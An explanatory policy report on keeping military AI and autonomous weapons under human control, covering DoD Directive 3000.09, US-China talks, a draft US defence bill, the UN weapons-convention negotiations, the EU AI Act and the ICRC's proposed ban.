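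Li also borrows two tests from international law for when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it pays or equips the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the particular act. The commander who chose the patrolling drone's area and type of target has something like overall control of the mission, but nobody has effective control of each strike. Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI by analogy but doesn't say which one a weapon should have to meet, although that choice would decide whether the drone is acceptable.

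### Nuclear weapons and the dialogue with the United States

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Su and Yuan (2023) had already surveyed Chinese analysts' work on the subject in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*.

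Read literally, the statement rules out a system that launches missiles by itself, for instance in retaliation after an attack has killed the leadership. But it covers only the final decision. Software may still interpret the warning sensors, estimate how long a leader has left to decide, and rank the possible responses. If a program mistakes a flock of birds for missiles and a president orders a launch as a result, the decision is still under human control in the statement's sense, even though the president didn't know there was no attack. Neither country can easily check on the other, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show what advice a computer gives in a command post.

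The US and Chinese governments took up AI again in September 2026, under Donald Trump. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

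The clearest account of the dialogue's purpose came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. These are mostly civilian safety measures, and the channel would be useful even between governments that disagree about everything else. It is not publicly clear whether the channel is working yet or whether the dialogue has held a formal session.

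Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. The two governments can agree that people should control AI even as they dispute access to chips.

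Bessent went further than Xi on military matters the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the understanding in three different ways. He says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved". Read strictly, the first version would forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode. The last would allow the patrolling drone to choose its own targets, because a person launched the operation.

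VOA reported that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks settles which version the presidents accepted. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

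## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The United States has had written rules on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets standards for designing, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions, and it requires senior officials to approve some of them. The directive applies to every part of the department, but it is not a law and does not ban any kind of weapon.

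The directive's main purpose is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive also counts human error and decoys as causes of "failure", so the definition covers the incident in which chaff drew the USS Jarrett's gun towards a friendly battleship. The drafters added that they did not want the lowest possible risk if that meant never engaging a target.

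The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, mostly by adding the Pentagon's AI principles and a flow chart of the approval process, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). But Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy. The additions give the "governable" principle more force for weapons than for the department's other AI, because officials who approve an autonomous weapon that uses AI must check that it is consistent with the principles.

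The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. Software that only proposes targets therefore seems to fall outside it, unless the software is part of a weapon. The directive also excludes cyber operations, so an AI agent that broke into enemy networks on its own would not need approval under this policy. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber operations.

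### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive sorts weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon that chooses and attacks targets on its own once activated is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. If the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon belongs to the "operator-supervised" subclass, which includes the Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

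A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones and choosing when to fire. A specific target group must be a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model. Without that restriction, a weapon would still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selected every enemy tank in a country.

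A homing missile that locks on to its target only after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the intended target is within the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The missile itself needs no feature that guarantees this. If the target drives away and a similar vehicle drives up, the missile may hit the wrong vehicle, but the department still classes it as a weapon whose targets people choose.

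There is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

### Judgment without a human in the loop

In its best-known phrase, the directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment can include deciding whether to launch a weapon at all, over which area, for how long and against what kind of target. A person therefore does not have to approve each attack, although many people read the phrase as requiring this. A captain who checks what else is flying nearby before switching a Phalanx gun to automatic mode has exercised human judgment over the use of force.

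The rest of the directive confirms this reading, because it sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. If a person had to approve every engagement, no autonomous weapon could pass, and the procedure would be pointless.

The directive encourages controllability but does not always require it. It does not require a human on the loop either. Operator supervision helps some weapons avoid senior review, but reviewers may still approve a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. Operators must have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", but the directive does not require that deactivation remain possible once the weapon is in flight.

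Critics object that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined, a point made in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The drafters reply that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and its setting. A fixed rule that a person must approve each target would prevent a ship from using its last defence against missiles, when the crew has only seconds to act. The same rule might be too weak for a slow weapon in a city, since a person could approve target after target without looking closely at any of them.

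The drafters are right that the level of human involvement has to vary, but the directive could have told reviewers to expect more of it as the area grows, the mission lengthens or more civilians are present. The law of war also uses vague words, such as "excessive" in the rule of proportionality, but lawyers and courts have argued in public about how that word applies to particular attacks. Reviews under the directive leave no such public record. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review since 2012. When asked about this at a January 2023 briefing, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. People outside the department therefore cannot learn what "appropriate" means by looking at what it has approved.

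### What designers and commanders must do

The directive's design requirements say that a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This is the closest the directive comes to a general stop rule, and the weapon itself may carry it out. A weapon that reaches its limit and cannot ask for input must stop, unlike the fictional medical vehicle that exceeded its limit when its message did not get through.

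Testing must be realistic, with someone playing an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which appears only when the parts of a system work together. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. This is partly to keep up with the enemy, but the directive also presents it as a way to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use.

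The operator's display must be easy for a trained person to understand, show the state of the system, and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs. The services must certify that operators are trained in what the weapon can do. They must also review that training periodically so that commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to mislead it. These rules cover the kind of knowledge that the captain of the Jarrett needed about chaff.

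The directive also mentions protection against tampering throughout, usually in the same sentence as unintended engagements. The department treats interference by "unauthorized parties" as a danger comparable to a weapon's own mistakes.

### A loitering munition on the approval path

Suppose a company offers the US Army a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and dives into it. This one can circle for two hours over a square ten kilometres wide. It listens for the signals of one model of enemy air-defence radar and attacks the first one it finds. It has no radio link, because the enemy would probably jam it, so nobody can contact the munition after launch.

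The first step is to classify the munition. It is autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of radar and an area rather than a specific target group. Small changes to the design or the intended use would change the classification.

| Version of the munition | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for any radar of one model, with no radio link | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same, with a link through which an operator can call it off | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because it hunts targets and does not defend against an attack |
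| Flies only to one known radar that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Circles over a staffed base under supervision and hits only incoming drones | Operator-supervised autonomous, for local defence | No |
| Carries a jammer in place of the warhead | Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force on equipment | No |

The exemption for local defence covers weapons that protect installations, crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they select equipment as targets. The Phalanx therefore does not need senior review. The 2023 text has a similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

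The word "intended" matters because a munition that flies to a single known radar could differ from one that searches only in its software settings. If the army declares that it will use only the first setting, the munition needs no senior review. To prevent abuse, the army must document its reasons for claiming an exemption, and commanders need approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. Both safeguards rely on the army being honest about its plans.

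The army in this case wants the searching version, so three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary of defence for policy, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. A working group of lawyers, testers and staff officers supports them.

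The officials first check whether the design allows appropriate human judgment. The army would argue that planners exercise it when they draw the square and choose the two-hour window. The officials then ask what the munition does at the edge of the square. It cannot get input from an operator, so it must break off the engagement by itself, and engineers need to decide where an armed aircraft with little fuel should come down.

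The officials also have to consider people and objects that are not targets. The munition recognises a radar by its signal and cannot tell whether the radar stands in a field or beside a hospital. The directive allows the army to address this risk through both the munition's design and the plan for using it, so the army could promise to launch only over areas that analysts have recently checked. That may work for a fixed radar, but a radar on a truck can reach a hospital car park during the two-hour flight. A careful reviewer might ask for a shorter flight, a camera or a radio link.

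The remaining checks before development cover safety and protection from tampering, test plans, plans to follow the AI principles if the munition uses AI, and a preliminary legal review. The test plan has to account for a clever enemy, who might switch the radar off as the munition approaches or put a cheap transmitter that emits the same signal on a school roof.

Years later, the army needs a second approval before it can field the munition. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in this review, and the reviewers now assess results. The army must have demonstrated that its training, displays and procedures allow appropriate judgment. It also needs a completed legal review, evidence that engineers can reprogram the munition fast enough to correct bad behaviour, and a way to detect changes in the enemy, the surroundings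 or the incoming data.

Monitoring may be especially easy to promise and hard to carry out. According to KJZZ, some officials in the GAO's survey of ten AI projects did not know whether monitoring would happen, though six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

Approval covers only the version of the munition that officials reviewed. If the army later wants to use it against ships' radars, or installs a substantially different recognition algorithm, the munition must go through both reviews again. The directive leaves the meaning of "substantially" to judgment, which matters for software that engineers update every few weeks.

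If a war began before the reviews were finished, any of the senior officials involved could ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver on grounds of "urgent military need". A waiver removes the two senior reviews but not the design standards or the separate duty to carry out a legal review. Without the senior reviews, however, no senior official would check whether the standards had been met. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may offer another way to avoid the senior reviews, because no statute requires them.

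Exempt weapons go through ordinary procurement, which the department is also speeding up. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, many of which would fall under the local-defence exemption. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that officials should grant interim approvals where tests suggest low or manageable risk. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. A missile hit the USS Stark while its gun was in standby, which is a reason to take the risk of delay seriously. But everyone in the programme can see a delay, whereas they can't all see a flaw that a longer test would have found.

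### How AI laboratories review a release

The companies that build general-purpose models also review them before release, under safety frameworks they write themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out two levels of dangerous capability, "high" and "critical", in fields that include biological weapons and cyberattacks. An internal advisory group examines the test results and planned safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which decides. A model at the high level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development.

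The Pentagon's and OpenAI's procedures both have a threshold that triggers extra scrutiny, a small group of senior people who decide, and a fresh review when the system changes enough. In both cases, the organisation that wants the system also approves it. Both procedures also make an exception for competitive pressure. The Pentagon has a waiver for urgent need, and OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

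The Pentagon's review and the AI laboratories' reviews differ most in what triggers them. The Pentagon can classify a weapon by its intended use because a weapon such as a loitering munition has a single purpose. A general-purpose model does not, so a laboratory has to measure the worst that anyone could do with it. A laboratory therefore learns the most after training, when it has a model to test, while the Pentagon can ask useful questions about a munition before it is built. The laboratories' method may suit the military better as it starts to put general-purpose models into its systems, because the intended use of such a model indicates little about what else it can do.

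The directive is meant to give operators more power over the machine, through clear displays, training and a way to switch functions off. Many of an AI laboratory's safeguards instead limit the user, for example by making the model refuse to help with a biological weapon. The Pentagon can assume that its operators are authorised because the chain of command has chosen and trained them, but a laboratory knows almost nothing about most of its customers.

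AI laboratories are more open than the Pentagon about results. They usually release a new model with a "system card" that reports test results and known faults. The company chooses what to include, but outsiders who use the model can check some of the claims and object. The Pentagon has good reasons not to publish the weaknesses of a munition that an enemy would exploit, but weaker reasons for withholding how many weapons it has reviewed and how many it has rejected.

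### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the purpose is to keep up with the technology and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum did not specify which rules should change.

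The 90 days ran out on 3 September. More than three weeks later, the Pentagon had still not released a revision, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. In early December, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had since finished one or what a new version would change. The department may have revised the directive without publishing it, as it had done with another important document that spring.

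Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he accepts that the 2023 directive works as a safeguard and questions whether 90 days is enough to analyse the effects of changing it. His most original argument is that faster approval could give enemies a way to damage US alliances. American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, and a government might withdraw them if its citizens died in an accident with an autonomous weapon. An enemy could try to cause such an accident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into firing on civilians or friendly troops, even if the weapon worked well in ordinary use.

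Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. One was how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the current directive largely leaves out.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Those systems come under a different document, the joint doctrine on how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in June, in a report that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes today's systems as having a human in the loop, who initiates actions, and predicts a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put the human on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future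 war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

These passages are forecasts and do not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not provide. Still, doctrine shapes what officers train for and what they ask engineers to build, and this edition treats human initiation of attacks as a practice that the armed forces may eventually give up.

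The Pentagon replied that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may accurately describe current practice if "AI" excludes older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx. But as a promise it goes well beyond the directive, which does not require a human in the loop and contains a procedure for approving weapons without one. A spokesperson's statement is also not binding, and if the department wanted to make it a rule, the overdue revision of the directive would be the obvious place to do so.

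### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could take part of the decision on autonomous weapons away from the Pentagon. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes rules on these weapons based largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The committee also urges the Pentagon in the draft to "maximize uses" of the technology.

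The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some of the detail that critics had found lacking. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers enough data to monitor them and keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements are close to full controllability and much stricter than the directive's. The loitering munition without a radio link could pass the Pentagon's reviews, but it is hard to see how anyone could supervise it as the draft requires.

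The bill would also write the senior reviews into law, putting them beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board. It would create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Much of the checking would fall to the Pentagon's independent testing office. The administration had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few people to test as thoroughly as the law would require.

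None of this was law at the start of December, and it was uncertain whether it would survive. The House and Senate have to agree on a single text before the president can sign it. The committee's draft also proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that only the Senate version contained that provision.

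The Pentagon has gone ahead with its own plan for such a command. In a memorandum of 30 November, the officials in charge set 1 October 2027 as the start date for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. They added that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If the command succeeds, the officials who carry out the senior reviews could have many more weapons to assess, under a directive that the department has orders to rewrite.

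## The UN negotiations on human control of autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but still have no treaty. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a text that defines these weapons and requires people to exercise control and judgment over them. Two months later, a larger conference allowed two more years to turn that text into an international instrument but did not decide whether the instrument will be binding.

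### A forum where one country can block the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's specific rules are in separate protocols. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), these cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but countries have yet to agree on one for autonomous weapons.

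The convention has 128 member states, including all the major military powers. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing from the country's Geneva mission, treats this as an important difference from some other weapons treaties. But the members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 1996 they tightened the protocol on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. The next year, governments that wanted a ban negotiated a separate treaty outside the convention, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Supporters of strong rules on autonomous weapons may likewise have to choose between a weak text that the main producers accept and a strong one that they ignore.

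The convention's members set up the expert group in 2016. From 2024 to 2026 the group met formally for thirty days under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The ambassador wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of objections. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

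### What the group counts as an autonomous weapon

A draft from March 2026 defines an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This definition includes the Phalanx gun in automatic mode but excludes software that only proposes targets, because a person has to act before anything fires.

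In den Bosch restored the word "identify" to the definition in December 2025 and added a subparagraph to answer fears that the word would narrow it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The fear was reasonable, because each function listed in the definition is another condition a weapon must meet before the rules cover it. The maker of a gun that fires at anything warm, for example, could argue that the gun doesn't identify anything. China's five criteria for "unacceptable" weapons have the same weakness to a much greater degree.

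Hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", according to an automatic and unofficial transcript from the United Nations. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, classifies weapons by intended use, so an army could avoid senior review by promising not to use a munition's search setting. Under In den Bosch's reading, that promise would not change how the munition is classified, because it would still be capable of searching.

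He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". A weapon is not autonomous if it attacks only a group that the people planning the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. It is autonomous if it selects targets within a class, such as all radars of one model. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction, which may have made the definition easier for American delegates to accept. Türkiye noted before the adoption that the definition is descriptive and leaves room for future understandings.

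### "Control" against "judgment"

For much of the negotiation, the drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The two terms became competing options because a person can exercise judgment entirely before launch, whereas control suggests that the person can still affect what the weapon does afterwards. An officer who studies a map, chooses a square and a two-hour window, and launches a munition with no radio link has used judgment, but states disagree about whether that officer has control.

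The Pentagon's directive refers only to judgment. In March 2026 the US delegation reportedly opposed the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations rejected as too weak. The US had a real reason to object, because if other governments read "control" as the power to stop a weapon at any moment, they could claim that a weapon the directive permits is unlawful.

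But "good faith" describes an officer's state of mind, and an officer can sincerely misjudge a weapon. The captain of the USS Jarrett presumably acted in good faith when the ship's gun locked on to a friendly vessel's chaff. A good-faith standard would excuse an officer's ignorance of the weapon, but under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, that ignorance is a failure of control.

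Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that human control is an important part of complying with the law of war, and that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. The remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. A government can accept human control on those terms without changing anything about its weapons, so agreement on the word "control" settles little by itself.

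In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate both called the final requirement "control and human judgment". If the transcripts have the order right, "human" describes only the judgment, and the wording no longer includes the phrase "human control", which the Americans disliked. Campaigners had already noticed that the older demand for "meaningful" control was losing support. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week whose organisers complained in its title of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

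States also argued about where in the draft the requirement for human control belongs. In den Bosch moved it in December 2025 from the part that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The placement affects which states are bound. If existing law already requires human control, every state is bound now, but if the duty is specific to these weapons, a state that rejects new rules can say it has no such duty until it signs a treaty.

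### What the measures would constrain

A commander or engineer would learn more from the measures that accompany the phrase. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group recommended in 2023 training operators and limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Later drafting also covered people's ability to intervene or deactivate the weapon, and mission changes that no person has approved. Human Rights Watch (2026), which urged states during the final session to adopt the draft, also lists oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

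The table shows how these measures apply to the loitering munition that spends two hours searching a ten-kilometre square for one model of radar, with no radio link.

| Measure | What it mainly constrains | Effect on the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target | The machine, through the target descriptions that engineers load | It may attack only that model of radar |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | The setting of use | Planners fix the two hours, the square and the number launched |
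| Ability to intervene or deactivate | The machine, and the operator who must be watching | It fails, because nobody can reach it |
| Training | The operator | The crew must know that a cheap transmitter can draw it off |
| No change of mission without human approval | The machine | If it finds no radar, it may not attack a missile launcher instead |
| Oversight by the chain of command | The people around the weapon | A responsible commander assesses the attack's legality |

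Only the ability to intervene or deactivate the weapon provides controllability in the strict sense. Limits on time and area substitute for it by bounding the damage a weapon can do when nobody can reach it. They also keep the planners' information current, since a check for civilians is more reliable ten minutes after it is made than two hours after. The limit on scale matters because identical software makes identical mistakes. If one munition mistakes a school's transmitter for a radar, fifty munitions over fifty towns may make the same error.

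Limits on where and when a weapon may operate still depend on the weapon's own equipment. The munition needs a clock to stop on time and a reliable position to stay inside its permitted area, so an enemy who jams satellite navigation can shift the area where it actually operates, even though the planned limits haven't changed.

Türkiye recorded an interpretation that would loosen the rule on changing missions. It reads paragraph 36(d) of the report as still allowing autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for navigation and self-protection. Navigation seems harmless as long as any detour stays within the limits a commander set, but self-protection raises a harder problem. Suppose a truck-mounted gun fires on the munition on its way to the radar. If a commander had authorised self-protection in advance, the munition could attack the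 truck, which is not a radar and which no person selected. Türkiye added that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, which would also make the version with no radio link easier to justify.

The text lost some of its protections concerning machine behaviour in the last days of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version does not refer to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the law of war, whereas the draft covered all international law.

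The loss of "design and development" may weaken the measures in the table the most. A commander can set a time limit on the morning of an attack, but nobody can add a radio receiver to a munition in flight, or make it refuse a change of mission if its engineers never planned for that. The loss of predictability is partly recoverable, because In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, and nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. But testers will find it easier to hold a manufacturer to an explicit requirement than to an implied one.

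### The European rule on civilian AI

The European Union has a binding rule on human oversight, though only for civilian AI. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state", which the Pentagon's "governable" principle does not require.

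Article 14 mainly constrains the machine and equips the operator to oversee it. It says that oversight should suit the context of use, but it sets no general limits on how long or over what area a system may run. The UN experts put more weight on the context of use and, by the end of the negotiations, almost none on design. Part of the difference comes from the consequences of stopping a system. An employer loses little by pausing a recruitment program, but a ship that pauses its defensive gun may be hit. This danger is a reason to have different rules on stopping for different weapons, but it doesn't explain why designers should have fewer duties when their product can kill.

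The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public or private body uses them. The munition with no radio link would otherwise fail Article 14, because nobody can interrupt it. The drafters explained that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force, but the governments meeting in Geneva have not agreed on any binding rules for human control. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if a company sells the same face-recognition software to an army and a police force, the act can apply to the police.

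### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, bans those whose effects people cannot predict well enough to limit, and regulates the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiations, partly because it prohibited using a weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit. The draft did not ban weapons that target people.

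The proposed wording would forbid weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any weapon whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of soldiers. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, but this change can happen within a second, and there may be no reliable sign of it for a sensor to detect. The ICRC also fears that armed groups would acquire these weapons and that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

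This ban would forbid a gun that fires at human figures but allow a weapon that attacks a tank with four people inside. The distinction makes more sense as a way to reduce mistaken attacks than as a way to stop machines from killing people, because a tank is nearly always a lawful target and a person may not be. Tank crews can surrender too, so the difference is one of degree. The surrender argument is still strong because it applies in a trench with no civilians nearby as well as in a city.

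For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and military radars. Its example of an excluded target is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target during the journey and a protected object once it returns to its normal route, but it looks the same to a sensor. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July version did not. The rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking some lawful targets, including a bridge that an army is using, though a commander could attack the bridge by other means. The rule wouldn't prevent the loitering munition's worst case, because a military radar in a hospital car park is still military by nature.

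### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, the United States, Israel and others oppose new binding rules. The Russian delegate argued in September that the law of war already applies in full to weapons with AI, that nobody has made a convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the harm from armed conflict. In 2023, India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and it has called a binding instrument premature.

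The best argument on this side is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if a machine can tell a military vehicle from an ambulance more reliably than a tired soldier can. The principle of distinction applies regardless of the technology, so a state that cannot comply with it when using a given weapon is already forbidden to use that weapon. But the argument depends on how well the machine performs outside the test range, and the Russian delegate gave no example of a weapon that can distinguish targets this reliably. The argument would also be more persuasive from a government that had defended the draft's references to predictability and reliability.

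By early September, 76 states had declared support for negotiating a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belong to the convention, which is a majority of its members but not a consensus. Austria's delegate argued at the preparatory meeting that governments need legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Türkiye had given one such interpretation a week earlier, when it said that the word "must" in several paragraphs binds each state only as far as its existing obligations go.

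Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and it said that each state should conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons according to its own obligations. Two countries could therefore buy the same weapon and accept different duties to check whether it is lawful. This weakens the claim that existing law already imposes the same requirements on every state, though it doesn't prove that a treaty would work, since states can attach reservations to treaties too.

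### Votes outside the convention

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so supporters of a treaty do much better there. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, while recognising that new technology might help protect civilians in some circumstances. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a new resolution on 29 October 2026 in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, which probably helps explain why the total is more than twice the number Human Rights Watch counted in September.

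Governments have also tried voluntary declarations, which are easier to agree on than treaties because they can exist without signatures. In February 2026, Spain hosted the third international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed a declaration of twenty principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China, whose military AI most worries the other countries, did not. About sixty countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024.

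### The November conference

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Both proposals, which Løvold describes, would have committed states to negotiating a treaty text.

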